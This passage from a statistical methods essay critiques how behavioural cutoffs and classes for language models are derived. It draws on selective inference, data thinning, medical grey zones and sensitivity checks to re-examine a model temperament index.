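Statisticians have since developed tests that account for the selection, an approach called selective inference. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means are equal. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, calculate this probability only over datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two groups. Those datasets all show some separation, so a large difference is less surprising.

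To calculate the corrected p-value, they move the two groups together or apart, keeping everything else fixed, and record the distances between the group means at which the algorithm still finds the same groups. In one of their examples, the means are 4 units apart, and the algorithm finds the groups at any distance above 2.8. The p-value is the probability of a distance of at least 4, given that it is above 2.8.

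The method applies to cutting a ranked list at its widest gap. Hierarchical clustering starts with each case in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The single linkage version measures the distance between two groups by their nearest members. With one score per model, the last merge joins the groups on either side of the widest gap.

We can therefore apply it to the Sociality scores. The group means are 0.17 apart and the gap between the groups is 0.06. If we slid the groups together by just over 0.01, another gap would be the widest and the cutoff would move. We should therefore compare the observed distance between the means only with distances above about 0.16. If we take the standard deviation of all ten scores, about 0.10, as the noise in each score, the p-value is 0.005 from an ordinary test and about 0.6 after the correction.

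This result depends heavily on the noise level. Gao and colleagues assume that this level is known and that the errors are normally distributed. If we instead use the spread within the two groups, about 0.04, the corrected p-value falls to about 0.05, but using that spread already assumes that the groups are real. Gao and colleagues show that overestimating the noise keeps the false-positive rate under control in large samples, but makes the test miss more real differences.

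The corrected test is also narrower than a test of whether classes exist. Gao and colleagues allow each case its own true mean and test whether these means have the same average in both groups. If the noise is the measurement error of a behavioural score, a small p-value shows that the models on one side would score higher on average if measured repeatedly. That would be true of any population in which models differ, including one where they differ smoothly.

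Gao and colleagues applied the test to measurements of gene activity in single cells. They took 600 cells of one type, with no known subgroups, and used an algorithm to divide them into three clusters. The ordinary p-values were all below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the corrected ones ranged from 0.20 to 0.70. In a mixture of three cell types, the corrected p-values were still below 10⁻²⁷, so the test can detect strong differences.

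The corrected test can also miss visible differences between groups. In data on the bills and flippers of 107 penguins, the algorithm split one species into two clusters, and the correction raised the p-value for the difference between them from 0.004 to 0.59. But for three pairs of clusters from different species that looked well separated, the corrected p-values were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. The distance between the clusters in each pair was close to the smallest at which the algorithm would have found them, so the test had little power. The test also has little power when models are divided at the widest gap in their scores and that gap is only slightly wider than the next widest.

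Holding back some of the cases does not remove the need for the correction, because the researcher still has to assign those cases to groups using their scores. Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary test on the held-back cases was still badly miscalibrated.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the approach to k-means, which reassigns cases over several rounds until the groups stop changing. A comparison restricted only by the final groups would be hard to compute, so Chen and Witten use only datasets that give the same assignments as the observed data in every round. Gao and colleagues note that such extra conditions can reduce power.

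*Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) points out that both tests assume the researcher chose which two clusters to compare without looking at the data. Someone who forms three groups and then compares the highest with the lowest breaks this assumption, because they chose the pair by its scores. The paper offers a test of several clusters at once. For groups based on several measurements, such as the four temperament axes, *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) provides a corrected test of one measurement at a time.

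### Splitting each measurement in two

Another remedy is to form the groups using one part of the data and compare them on an independent part. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, divide each case's measurement, so that every case appears in both parts. For a count, such as the number of scenarios in which a model reversed its opinion, data thinning amounts to splitting the scenarios at random into two sets. A researcher with ten scenarios per model can group the models by their results on five scenarios and compare the groups on the other five. The two parts are independent if the model's responses to different scenarios are. Scenarios written from the same template should therefore go into the same set.

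If the models are all identical, the expected difference on the second pile is zero. If they differ smoothly and the scores from the two piles have a correlation of 0.8, the formula above gives a d of 1.66 even though there are no classes. Thinning removes the part of the difference caused by measurement error, but not the part caused by cutting a smooth range in two.

When only a final score is available, the researcher has to add artificial noise to split it into two parts. For bell-shaped errors with variance σ², the first part is a fraction ε of the score plus random noise with variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and the second part is the rest of the score. The parts are independent only if the researcher knows σ². Neufeld and colleagues show that using a wrong value, s², leaves a covariance of ε(1 − ε)(σ² − s²) between them. For example, if the researcher splits the scores equally but assumes half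 the true variance, the two parts have a correlation of one third. Grouping identical models by the first part would then give a d of about 0.55 between the groups on the second part.

Data fission, an earlier method by Leiner and colleagues, also adds noise. For normally distributed data with a known variance, it is equivalent to thinning up to a change of scale. For most other distributions, the parts it produces are not independent. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that thinning and ordinary sample splitting are special cases of one procedure.

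These methods are hard to apply when the classes are real. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* that the calculation then requires the variance within each class, which researchers cannot estimate without already knowing the classes the test is supposed to establish. The variance of the whole sample is too large because it includes the distance between the classes. For two equally sized classes, each with a variance of 1, whose means are 2 apart, the overall variance is 2. Using the overall variance makes the two parts of each score negatively correlated within a class. If the algorithm then splits one real class in two, the test can find a false difference between the pieces.

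Even when the split is correct, data thinning can only measure how well a procedure performs on average, not how well it performed on one particular dataset. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the parts are independent across repeated samples but not once the original observation is fixed. With a fixed total, a high first part means a low second part.

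### Cutoffs for medical tests

Medical researchers have directly measured the effect of choosing cutoffs from data, because they can check a test's results against a diagnosis. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Many choose the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In a small sample, the chosen cutoff often scores highest partly by chance, so its accuracy in that sample is too high.

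Leeflang and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, estimated the size of this error. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84 per cent, they appeared to be about 90 per cent in studies of 40 patients and 86 per cent in studies of 200.

Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, used real data from 13,255 people who had taken the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. They treated these people as a population and drew 1,000 samples of each of several sizes. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, did the same with 44,503 people from 100 studies of another questionnaire, the PHQ-9.

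| Questionnaire | People per sample | Best cutoff in the population | Cutoffs chosen in the samples | Samples that found the best cutoff | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 100 | 11 | 5 to 17 | 30% | 6.5 points |
| Edinburgh | 1,000 | 11 | 8 to 13 | 71% | 1.4 points |
| PHQ-9 | 100 | 8 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 6.4 points |
| PHQ-9 | 1,000 | 8 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 1.8 points |

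Specificity was off by little more than a point on average. Sensitivity was off by more because it depends only on the people with depression. They made up a tenth of the PHQ-9 population, so a sample of 100 contained about ten of them.

Levis and colleagues also applied the population's best cutoff, 8, to every sample without refitting it. The average error in sensitivity was then less than one point at every sample size. This shows that choosing the cutoff caused the bias, since estimates from small samples with a fixed cutoff were imprecise but not systematically too high.

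In these simulations the chosen cutoffs varied widely, even though all the samples came from one population. Researchers who find different best cutoffs in different groups of patients often conclude that each group needs its own, but chance alone could produce such differences. Two panels of language models could likewise produce different cutoffs without differing in any systematic way.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a diagnostic interview can check whether a person who takes a depression questionnaire meets the criteria for depression, but nobody has a comparable diagnosis for whether a model is truly "Guided" or "Connected". The classes therefore have no sensitivity or specificity to overstate, and the procedure instead exaggerates the separation between the groups. Larger samples reduce the bias in sensitivity, which fell to between one and two points with 1,000 people,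 but a median split of a bell curve gives a d of 2.65 however many models there are.

### Confidence thresholds in 51 languages

Some cutoffs for language models can be checked against a right answer. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) studied services that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. A developer can accept the top answer automatically when its probability exceeds a threshold, and pass the other requests to a person. Among other things, the researchers examined whether a threshold fitted to a small sample would keep the error rate among automatically handled requests to 5 per cent.

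For OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Yao and colleagues had 150 labelled requests in each of 51 languages. They used 83 of them to find the lowest threshold that met the 5 per cent limit in that language, and the other 67 to test it. The threshold failed to meet the limit in 17 languages. When they instead split the 150 requests in half at random, 200 times, the thresholds failed to meet the limit in 47 per cent of the tests on average.

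Overfitting explains only part of this failure rate. A threshold with a true error rate of exactly 5 per cent will exceed the limit in roughly half of all tests by chance. Yao and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger set of requests and three services. Thresholds fitted to 83 requests exceeded the limit in 54 to 62 per cent of tests, and those fitted to 500 exceeded it in 49 to 53 per cent. The extra data removed most of the excess over one half. To reduce the failures further, a developer would have to aim for an error rate below 5 per cent.

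Yao and colleagues also tried a method that accepts a threshold only if the data show, with 90 per cent confidence, that its true error rate is at most 5 per cent. This takes at least 45 handled requests without a mistake, because at a 5 per cent error rate, 45 correct answers in a row would occur just under 10 per cent of the time. At the strictest threshold, no language had more than 26 handled requests in the fitting sample, so the method accepted none. With 500 labelled requests per language, it accepted a threshold in 87 and 78 per cent of cases on two of the services, but in 18 per cent on gpt-6-luna.

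The same arithmetic applies to behavioural classes if researchers find an external criterion for them. To show with 90 per cent confidence that a label is wrong for at most one model in twenty, they would need at least 45 independent models, all labelled correctly.

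## Models close to a cutoff and the use of a middle category

A cutoff at 0.30 separates a model that scores 0.29 from one that scores 0.31, although a different choice of prompts could easily have reversed their order. Measurement error can therefore decide the label of a model near a cutoff, though it hardly affects models far from one. Researchers handle models near a cutoff in several ways, including putting them in a class called Mixed or leaving them unclassified.

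### The chance of a wrong label

A model's true score is the one it would get over all relevant prompts. Scores from different samples of prompts scatter around it, roughly in a normal curve whose standard deviation is called the standard error. The label is wrong when the observed score falls on the other side of the cutoff from the true one. In *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees*, Rudner (2001) calculates how often this happens in exams with a pass mark. For a given true score, he divides its distance from the cutoff by the standard error and takes the area of the normal curve beyond that point.

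| Distance from the cutoff, in standard errors | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

In practice we know only the observed score, so the table applies only if true scores just above and just below the cutoff are about equally common. If most models have true scores below the cutoff, a model with an observed score slightly above it is more likely to be mislabelled than the table suggests.

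Even a fairly long test makes many such errors. In Rudner's example, a 50-question exam with a pass mark near the 40th percentile classifies 88.5 per cent of people correctly, but it fails 8.5 per cent of those who should pass and passes 15.8 per cent of those who should fail. Someone who should fail would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. A developer could likewise improve the chance of getting the desired label by retesting a borderline model on fresh prompts until it got that label.

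### Ten scenarios per model

The Compliance axis of the Model Temperament Index shows how large the error can be. For each model that gave way under pressure, Jeong published the average turn of the first reversal. The averages are 2.57 for mistral and 3.29 for smollm2, or about 18/7 and 23/7, which fits seven reversals each. At a flip rate of 0.70, seven reversals means ten scenarios.

The usual standard error of a share p from n scenarios is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the four models that never reversed their opinion, p = 0, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though ten scenarios leave the true rate uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals based on this formula are also too narrow at less extreme scores. In their simulations, nominal 95 per cent intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per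 cent of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The 95 per cent Wilson interval contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate instead of the observed one.

The table gives the Wilson interval for each published result. The last three columns give the probability of each class in a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all flip rates as equally likely.

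| Reversals in ten scenarios | Models | 95% Wilson interval | Independent (below 0.30) | Mixed | Guided (above 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exaone3.5, qwen3, phi4-mini, llama3.1-base | 0.00 to 0.28 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 | deepseek-r1 | 0.11 to 0.60 | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| 5 | llama3.1, gemma3 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 8% | 68% | 25% |
| 7 | mistral, smollm2 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0% | 29% | 70% |
| 10 | gemma2 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

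Only the five models that always or never gave way can be classified with confidence. A model with five reversals in ten could belong to any of the three classes. So could a model with three, but only just. A model with seven could be Guided or Mixed.

Ten scenarios are too few to establish that a model is Mixed, whatever the result. The Mixed range is 0.30 wide, but with ten scenarios the 95 per cent confidence interval around a score near the middle covers about half the scale. A test would need at least 43 scenarios to place a model inside the range with 95 per cent confidence, and with 43 the model would have to reverse its opinion in exactly 19.

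Jeong ran the models at temperature 0, without random variation in the output, so running the same ten scenarios again should produce the same reversals. The uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios. If a model would give way in 70 per cent of all the scenarios Jeong might have written, it would have a 35 per cent chance of giving way in six or fewer of ten drawn at random. It would then get a dash for Mixed instead of a G. If several scenarios covered similar topics, the intervals would understate the real uncertainty.

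### Bands, intervals and refusals

The simplest remedy is a middle band of fixed width. Jeong uses bands 0.10 wide on Reactivity and Sociality and 0.30 wide on Compliance, but does not relate these widths to measurement error. A fixed band offers less protection when there are fewer prompts, because the scores vary more.

A researcher can instead base the width of the band on the measurement error. Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007), in *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, call such a band the unreliability interval. It contains the people whom a test would misclassify in more than a chosen share of repetitions, here one in ten. With a cutoff in the middle of the scale, the interval runs from 3.02 to 6.98 on a test of ten yes-or-no questions and from 16 to 24 on a test of forty. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore narrows it from about 40 to 20 per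 cent of the scale.

Many people fall inside the interval around the cutoff where labels are unreliable. On a ten-question test with moderately informative questions and a cutoff at the population median, only 58 per cent of people would get the right label in at least nine out of ten repetitions. With forty questions, 79 per cent would. Emons and colleagues conclude that short tests should be used to classify only people outside the interval.

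Another approach is to calculate an interval for each model and assign a class only if the whole interval lies on one side of the cutoff. On Compliance, this rule would leave five of the ten models without a class. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a less strict version to screen confidence signals. A model past the cutoff is Indeterminate unless its whole interval is also past a second, slightly more lenient limit.

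*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines an error rule with a fixed band to classify whether a language model's grasp of a drug name comes from its ending, its stem or the whole word. The paper tests each of 653 names against ten sets of invented variants. A name counts as "No signal" unless its average signal minus one standard deviation exceeds 0.1. The remaining names go to the leading explanation if it is ahead by at least 0.1, and otherwise to "Mixed signal". The error rule is strict, since one standard deviation across ten variants is about three standard errors of the average. It also puts names with a strong but erratic signal in the same class as names with none, so "Not established" would be a better label for that class than "No signal".

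The penalty for mistakes can also determine the width of a middle band. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may decline to classify, an option now called the reject option. Let a wrong label carry a penalty of 1, a refusal a penalty of c and a correct label no penalty. If a class has probability p, assigning it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should assign it only when 1 − p is less than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where a label requires a probability above 0.8. It adds that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is known to be above that limit.

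If the penalty for withholding a letter is c = 0.2, Chow's rule would give a Compliance letter to the five models at the extremes and withhold one from the other five, as the Wilson interval does. At c = 0.4, it would withhold a letter only from deepseek-r1, whose most likely class has a probability of 54 per cent. If true scores are equally common on both sides of a single cutoff, the rule withholds a letter from models within 0.84 standard errors of the cutoff at c = 0.2, and within 1.64 at c = 0.05.

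*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a case is left unlabelled because the classes are hard to tell apart, from novelty rejection, where the case is unlike anything used to build the classifier. The base version of llama3.1 may be a case for novelty rejection, even though its flip rate of zero is as far from the cutoffs as a score can be on that side. Jeong had to adapt the prompts for it because it has no chat interface, excluded it from the main correlations as a different category of agent, and detected opinions by searching for keywords. A model that never states a clear opinion can't be recorded as reversing one, so the I in its code may not mean the same as the I in qwen3's.

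### Grey zones in medicine

Doctors have a similar problem with blood tests. In *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, Coste and Pouchot (2003) proposed dividing results into positive, negative and a grey zone between them. The width of the zone depends on how far apart the average results of healthy and ill people are, how much results vary, and how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable in the situation.

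Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, discusses an example of iron deficiency. One patient in ten has the condition, so the odds before testing are 1 to 9. Treating a healthy patient does little harm, so a positive result only has to raise the probability of deficiency to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. To do that, the result must be 21 times as likely in a deficient patient as in a healthy one. Missing a case is serious, so a negative result must lower the probability to 0.1 per cent. Under these requirements, 88 per cent of patients fell in the grey zone.

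Landsheer also compared three methods on a blood marker for carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, with data from 75 carriers and 134 other women. Fixing the sensitivity and specificity in advance, here at 95 per cent, left 53 per cent of the women undecided. Coste and Pouchot's grey zone left 42 per cent undecided. The third method left 20 per cent undecided, because it sets aside only the results around the point where the two groups' distributions cross and a result is equally likely to come from either. *Availability and threshold of the vasoactive-inotropic score for predicting early extubation* tested a score for predicting which heart-surgery patients could come off a ventilator early, and the grey zone held 49.3 per cent of patients.

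Only part of this method can be applied to behavioural classes, because there is no diagnosis to calculate a grey zone from. A researcher can still measure how much a model's score varies between samples of prompts and state which mistakes would be serious. For example, a company worried about an over-compliant assistant could require strong evidence before calling a model Independent and much less before calling it Guided.

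### The price of a middle category

A middle category replaces one boundary with two, and models can be close to either. On Compliance, deepseek-r1 is at the lower edge of the Mixed range, and one fewer reversal would have made it Independent. One fewer reversal would also have moved mistral and smollm2 from Guided to Mixed. A single scenario could therefore have changed the class of three models in ten.

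The band does make the worst mistakes rarer. If a model's true flip rate is 0.50, a ten-scenario test with a single cutoff at 0.45 would put it in the lower class 38 per cent of the time. With Jeong's two cutoffs, the same test would label it Independent 5 per cent of the time and Guided 17 per cent. Most of the remaining errors are between neighbouring classes, and these matter less if users treat Mixed as a reason to look at the score.

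"Mixed" can mean that a model gives way about half the time, or that the test was too short to show how it behaves. Running more scenarios would resolve the second case, but in the first it would only confirm that the model is mixed. A dash in a four-letter code could mean either, so a scheme that includes both cases needs separate labels, such as Mixed and Undetermined.

Leaving the middle category out of later comparisons can also make a cutoff look more accurate and change the make-up of the group. In Landsheer's data, sensitivity and specificity were 0.73 and 0.88, in some order, when a single cutoff classified everyone, and 0.86 and 0.93 among the women outside the widest band. The blood marker was the same, and the figures rose because the hard cases had been excluded. That band also removed 65 per cent of the non-carriers but only 31 per cent of the carriers, so carriers made up a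 larger share of the women who remained.

When the score itself defines the classes, leaving out the middle category exaggerates the difference between the other classes, as it did with the outer thirds of a bell curve. Splitting the ten flip rates at 0.45, the midpoint of the Mixed range, gives a Cohen's d of 3.6, while comparing only the Guided and Independent models gives 7.3. A fair report would therefore state the share of models in the middle category and the results with those models included.

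### The index's codes under its own cutoffs

The printed codes also never use Jeong's middle category, Mixed (written as a dash), for Reactivity or Sociality, two of the three axes that have it. Yet Jeong writes that models near the boundaries are appropriately assigned Mixed, mainly with those two axes in mind. Applying the published cutoffs to the published scores changes one letter in the code of each of five models.

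| Model | Axis | Score | Mixed range | Printed code | Code under the published cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral | Sociality | 0.182 | 0.15 to 0.25 | FGST | FG–T |
| phi4-mini | Sociality | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.25 | FIST | FI–T |
| qwen3 | Reactivity | 0.201 | 0.20 to 0.30 | AICT | –ICT |
| gemma2 | Reactivity | 0.225 | 0.20 to 0.30 | AGCT | –GCT |
| smollm2 | Reactivity | 0.295 | 0.20 to 0.30 | FGST | –GST |

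The printed letters on both axes are what a single cutoff at 0.25 would give. Jeong also describes the code as having 2⁴ = 16 types, which is correct only without a middle category. Perhaps Jeong assigned the letters under an earlier two-class scheme and added the Mixed ranges later, though the paper doesn't say so. Rounding does not explain the differences. The scores of qwen3 and smollm2 are close to the edges of the Mixed range, but both still count as Mixed when rounded to two decimals.

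The corrected codes group no models at all. There are ten of them, one for each model, instead of the nine that Jeong printed.

Mistral and smollm2 therefore no longer share the code that Jeong cites as evidence that temperament does not depend on size. Their codes are now FG–T and –GST, which agree in two of four letters. Jeong also cites gemma2 and gemma3, which differ in size too and shared three of four letters, but they now share only two.

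The scores have not changed, and mistral and smollm2 score within 0.06 of each other on every axis. Jeong could have compared the two models on their scores instead of their codes. Even that comparison would be rough, because both models score 0.70 on Compliance but their true flip rates there could be as far apart as 0.40 and 0.89.

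## What shifting the cutoffs can and cannot show

Researchers who take cutoffs from their own data often add a sensitivity check. They move the cutoffs a little, label the models again and calculate the share that change class, called the reclassification rate. This rate mostly reflects how many models score close to the cutoffs, so a low rate is not evidence that the classes are real.

### The check on the Model Temperament Index

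Jeong reports that moving the cutoffs by 0.05 would reclassify two or three models, mainly on Reactivity and Sociality, and takes this as confirmation that models near a boundary belong in the Mixed class. But it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the scheme, since the cutoffs would have looked robust if no model had changed class, and the Mixed class would have looked even more necessary if six had. A shift of 0.05 can reclassify only models that score within 0.05 of a cutoff, so any reclassified models will be near a boundary, wherever the cutoffs are placed.

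We can repeat the check using the published cutoffs and scores. The table shows the results of shifting all the cutoffs together. The last column gives the share of shifts between −0.05 and +0.05 that leave a model's code unchanged.

| Model | Published cutoffs | All 0.05 higher | All 0.05 lower | Shifts that keep the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1 | A–ST | A–ST | –––T | 61% |
| mistral | FG–T | FGST | FG–T | 82% |
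| exaone3.5 | FICT | FICT | FICT | 100% |
| qwen3 | –ICT | AICT | –ICT | 51% |
| gemma2 | –GCT | AGCT | –GCT | 75% |
| phi4-mini | FI–T | FI–T | FICT | 80% |
| llama3.1-base | FISB | FISB | FI–B | 80% |
| deepseek-r1 | F–CT | FI–T | F–CT | 50% |
| gemma3 | A–CT | A–CT | A–CT | 100% |
| smollm2 | –GST | –GST | FG–T | 55% |

Raising the cutoffs changes the codes of four models, and lowering them changes the codes of four others, so eight of the ten models change in total. On Reactivity, two models change letter when the cutoffs rise and two when they fall. On Sociality, two change when the cutoffs rise and four when they fall. One letter changes on Compliance and none on Resilience, although deepseek-r1 exceeds the raised Resilience cutoff of 0.75 by less than 0.003.

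Jeong's smaller count probably comes from applying a single cutoff of 0.25 on Reactivity and Sociality, which matches the printed letters on those axes. Raising that cutoff to 0.30 reclassifies two models (smollm2 and deepseek-r1), and lowering it to 0.20 reclassifies three (qwen3, gemma2 and phi4-mini). The paper reports the same counts, although Jeong does not describe the calculation. If Jeong did the check this way, it tested a scheme with no Mixed class on these two axes and could not confirm anything about that class.

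Applying the check to the published cutoffs doesn't test the Mixed class either. The Mixed ranges on Reactivity and Sociality are 0.10 wide, so a shift of 0.05 moves them by half their width. A model in the lower half of a range falls outside it when the range moves up, and a model in the upper half does when it moves down. All five Mixed letters on these axes therefore change under one of the two shifts, but this would happen with almost any scores.

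A shift of 0.05 is too small to be useful on Compliance. Flip rates come in steps of 0.1, so the shift is half of one scenario and can affect only a model that scores exactly on a cutoff, as deepseek-r1 does. It is also about a third of the standard error of a flip rate of 0.50, which is 0.16 with ten scenarios. A shift of 0.15 would change the classes of five models: deepseek-r1, mistral and smollm2 when the cutoffs rise, and llama3.1 and gemma3 when they fall. The other five models gave way in all ten scenarios or in none, and they are the only ones that can be classified with confidence from ten scenarios.

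### Why a stable plateau is weak evidence

Sometimes a researcher can move a cutoff a long way without changing any labels, because no model's score falls in that range. If the cutoff is 0.50 and the nearest models score 0.40 and 0.60, every cutoff between those two scores gives the same labels. If the researcher chose the cutoff because the gap was wide, the unchanged labels are not further evidence of a natural boundary.

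A plateau therefore needs the same comparison with chance as a gap. In ten scores drawn from a uniform population, the widest gap averages 31 per cent of the range, so a cutoff in its middle can typically move by about 15 per cent of the range in either direction without reclassifying any model. The next model from the same population would have about a one in four chance of scoring inside that gap.

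On Jeong's Resilience axis, any cutoff from 0.54 to 0.75 gives the models the same letters. This plateau is wide because one model, the base version of llama3.1, scored far below the rest. The screen of twenty frontier models that its author later corrected also had a plateau.

An unstable result is more informative than a stable one. If many models change class when the cutoff moves by less than the measurement error, their labels are unreliable, whether or not real classes exist.

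Statisticians have studied a related argument in cluster analysis, where researchers often choose the number of groups that gives the most stable results (von Luxburg, 2010, *Clustering stability*). Mourer (2020) objects in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* that stability alone cannot reveal when the number is too small. For example, if a population has three tight groups at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, an algorithm that looks for two will merge the first two groups in every sample. Mourer proposes also requiring that no group can itself be stably divided. A footnote in *Clustering is Easy When ....What?* (2015) describes theoretical results on stability across independent samples as mainly negative.

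A division can be stable even when there are no groups. If k-means divides 1,000 scores from a uniform population in two, the cutoff differs from the midpoint by at most about 2 per cent of the range in 95 per cent of samples. This happens because the best place to divide an even spread in two is the middle.

### From one cutoff to the whole pipeline

Moving one cutoff is the narrowest kind of sensitivity check. The table lists the main kinds, starting with the narrowest.

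| What the researcher varies | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|
| One cutoff | Which models score close to it |
| Several cutoffs, in a grid | Whether a conclusion depends on one combination |
| The rule for choosing cutoffs | Whether other reasonable rules give the same classes |
| The models | Whether one model or family determines the cutoffs |
| The prompts | Whether the classes survive a new set of scenarios |
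| The whole pipeline | Which choices affect the classes most |

In Jeong's Reactivity scores, the class of four models depends on the rule used to set the cutoff. Placing the cutoff in the widest gap puts it at 0.50, with only the base model above it, while k-means and a median split both divide the models five and five. On Sociality, all three rules give the same division.

To vary the models, a researcher leaves out one at a time and derives the cutoff again. Without the base model, the widest gap on Reactivity puts the cutoff at 0.26 instead of 0.50, and five of the remaining nine models move from the low class to the high one. Leaving out smollm2 instead creates a new widest gap around 0.29, and four models change class. The Sociality classes are much more stable. They change only when mistral is left out, and then only phi4-mini moves. Related models can hold a cutoff in place when only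 one of them is removed, so the researcher should also leave out whole families. Removing both Meta models or both Google models does not change the Sociality classes.

New prompts test the scores themselves. A model that gives way in 70 per cent of all relevant scenarios would get the same Compliance class from two independent sets of ten scenarios only 54 per cent of the time. Changes of language or subject can shift the scores of many models at once. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) repeated a test of 18 value dilemmas on eight models with the prompts translated into English. The models' profiles moved by about 0.20 on average, but Claude Opus still scored below Claude Haiku. The order held on a separate set of questions about taste, such as choosing a café name, though Opus fell from 0.34 to 0.03 and Haiku from 0.77 to 0.53. A cutoff at 0.50 would have given each model the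 same label on both sets of questions, but a cutoff at 0.60 would have moved Haiku to the lower class on the taste questions.

In a bootstrap, the researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the tested models, with replacement, and repeats every step, including the choice of cutoffs. Doing this many times shows how much the cutoffs and labels vary. A resample of ten omits any given model 35 per cent of the time. When it omits the base model, the widest gap on Reactivity lies among the other nine models. The method is awkward for rules based on gaps, because a resample of ten contains only about 6.5 different models on average and so tends to have wider gaps than the original sample. If the sample includes related models, the researcher should draw whole families instead of single models.

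A multiverse analysis repeats the study under every reasonable combination of choices about the data and the method. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel described the approach in the psychology paper *Increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis* (2016), which *Transect* (2026) cites in its work on evaluating AI agents. A specification curve plots the results in order of size and shows which choices produced each one.

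For Jeong's index, one of these choices is whether to score Reactivity by length alone, as in the published results, or by the average of wording and length. Using the average with the same cutoffs changes the Reactivity letters of six models, while moving the cutoffs by 0.05 in either direction changes those of two. A check that only moves the cutoffs would miss this larger source of uncertainty.

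Results can also depend on the software that scores the text. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports a multiverse analysis of a published study in computational social science, with the choices registered in advance. Switching from one language model to another could change the estimates, and one fine-tuned model failed completely in 36 cases. Published studies rarely document such failures, according to the paper.

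The share of combinations of cutoffs that support a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. The researcher chooses which combinations to include, some are more sensible than others, and all of them reuse the same models.

### Fixed labels and re-derived labels

When researchers leave out a model or change the prompts, they can either keep the original labels or derive the cutoffs and labels again. If they keep the labels, they test only whether a result depends on the omitted data given those classes. The omitted model still helped set the cutoffs, so the check cannot show how much the classification depended on that model.

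Splitting Jeong's Sociality scores at 0.25 gives a Cohen's d of about 4.5. If we keep the labels and leave out each model in turn, d stays between 4.2 and 6.0. A large d is to be expected, because the models were grouped by the same scores that d compares. Deriving the labels again would not solve this problem, because each new split would also separate high scores from low ones. Counting how many models change class is therefore a better check than seeing whether d stays large.

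Shifting the cutoffs by a fixed amount is only part of re-deriving them. It relabels the models without repeating the procedure that produced the cutoffs, so it cannot show how much the cutoffs might have differed with another sample. In simulations by Levis and colleagues, samples of 100 people from one population produced cutoffs from 2 to 21 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Shifting a cutoff by one point in either direction would have covered little of that range.

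### A sweep of 27 combinations

*Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models that accept video can judge personality. For each of 1,104 short videos, a model rated the speaker on five traits, explained its ratings and answered questions about the speaker's behaviour. It passed the rating task if it got at least half of the traits right, the explanation task if a judge model gave its explanation at least 7 out of 10, and the question task if it answered at least half of the questions correctly. The researchers ranked the models by the share of videos on which they passed all three tasks.

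They then tried cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for ratings and for questions, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for explanations, which makes 27 combinations. For each combination, they redetermined which videos each model had passed. The rank correlation with the original order, which is 1 when the order is identical, ranged from 0.925 to 1.000. The top three proprietary models and the top three open models stayed the same in 21 combinations. All six exceptions used the strictest cutoff for explanations, which lowered the best model's pass rate from 33.5 per cent to about 4.7 per cent.

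At most 18 of the 27 combinations in the grid are different, because with five traits, cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.6 both require three correct ratings.

Kang and colleagues, unlike Jeong, state what a stable result would look like. The rank correlation should be at least 0.9, the top three should not change, and the differences between proprietary and open models on each task should keep their direction. The ranking met the first condition in every combination but failed the second in six. As the researchers acknowledge, the third could not fail, because they calculate those differences from accuracies and scores that do not involve the cutoffs. The overall ranking is fairly robust, partly because pass rates vary widely, from 0 to 33.5 per cent.

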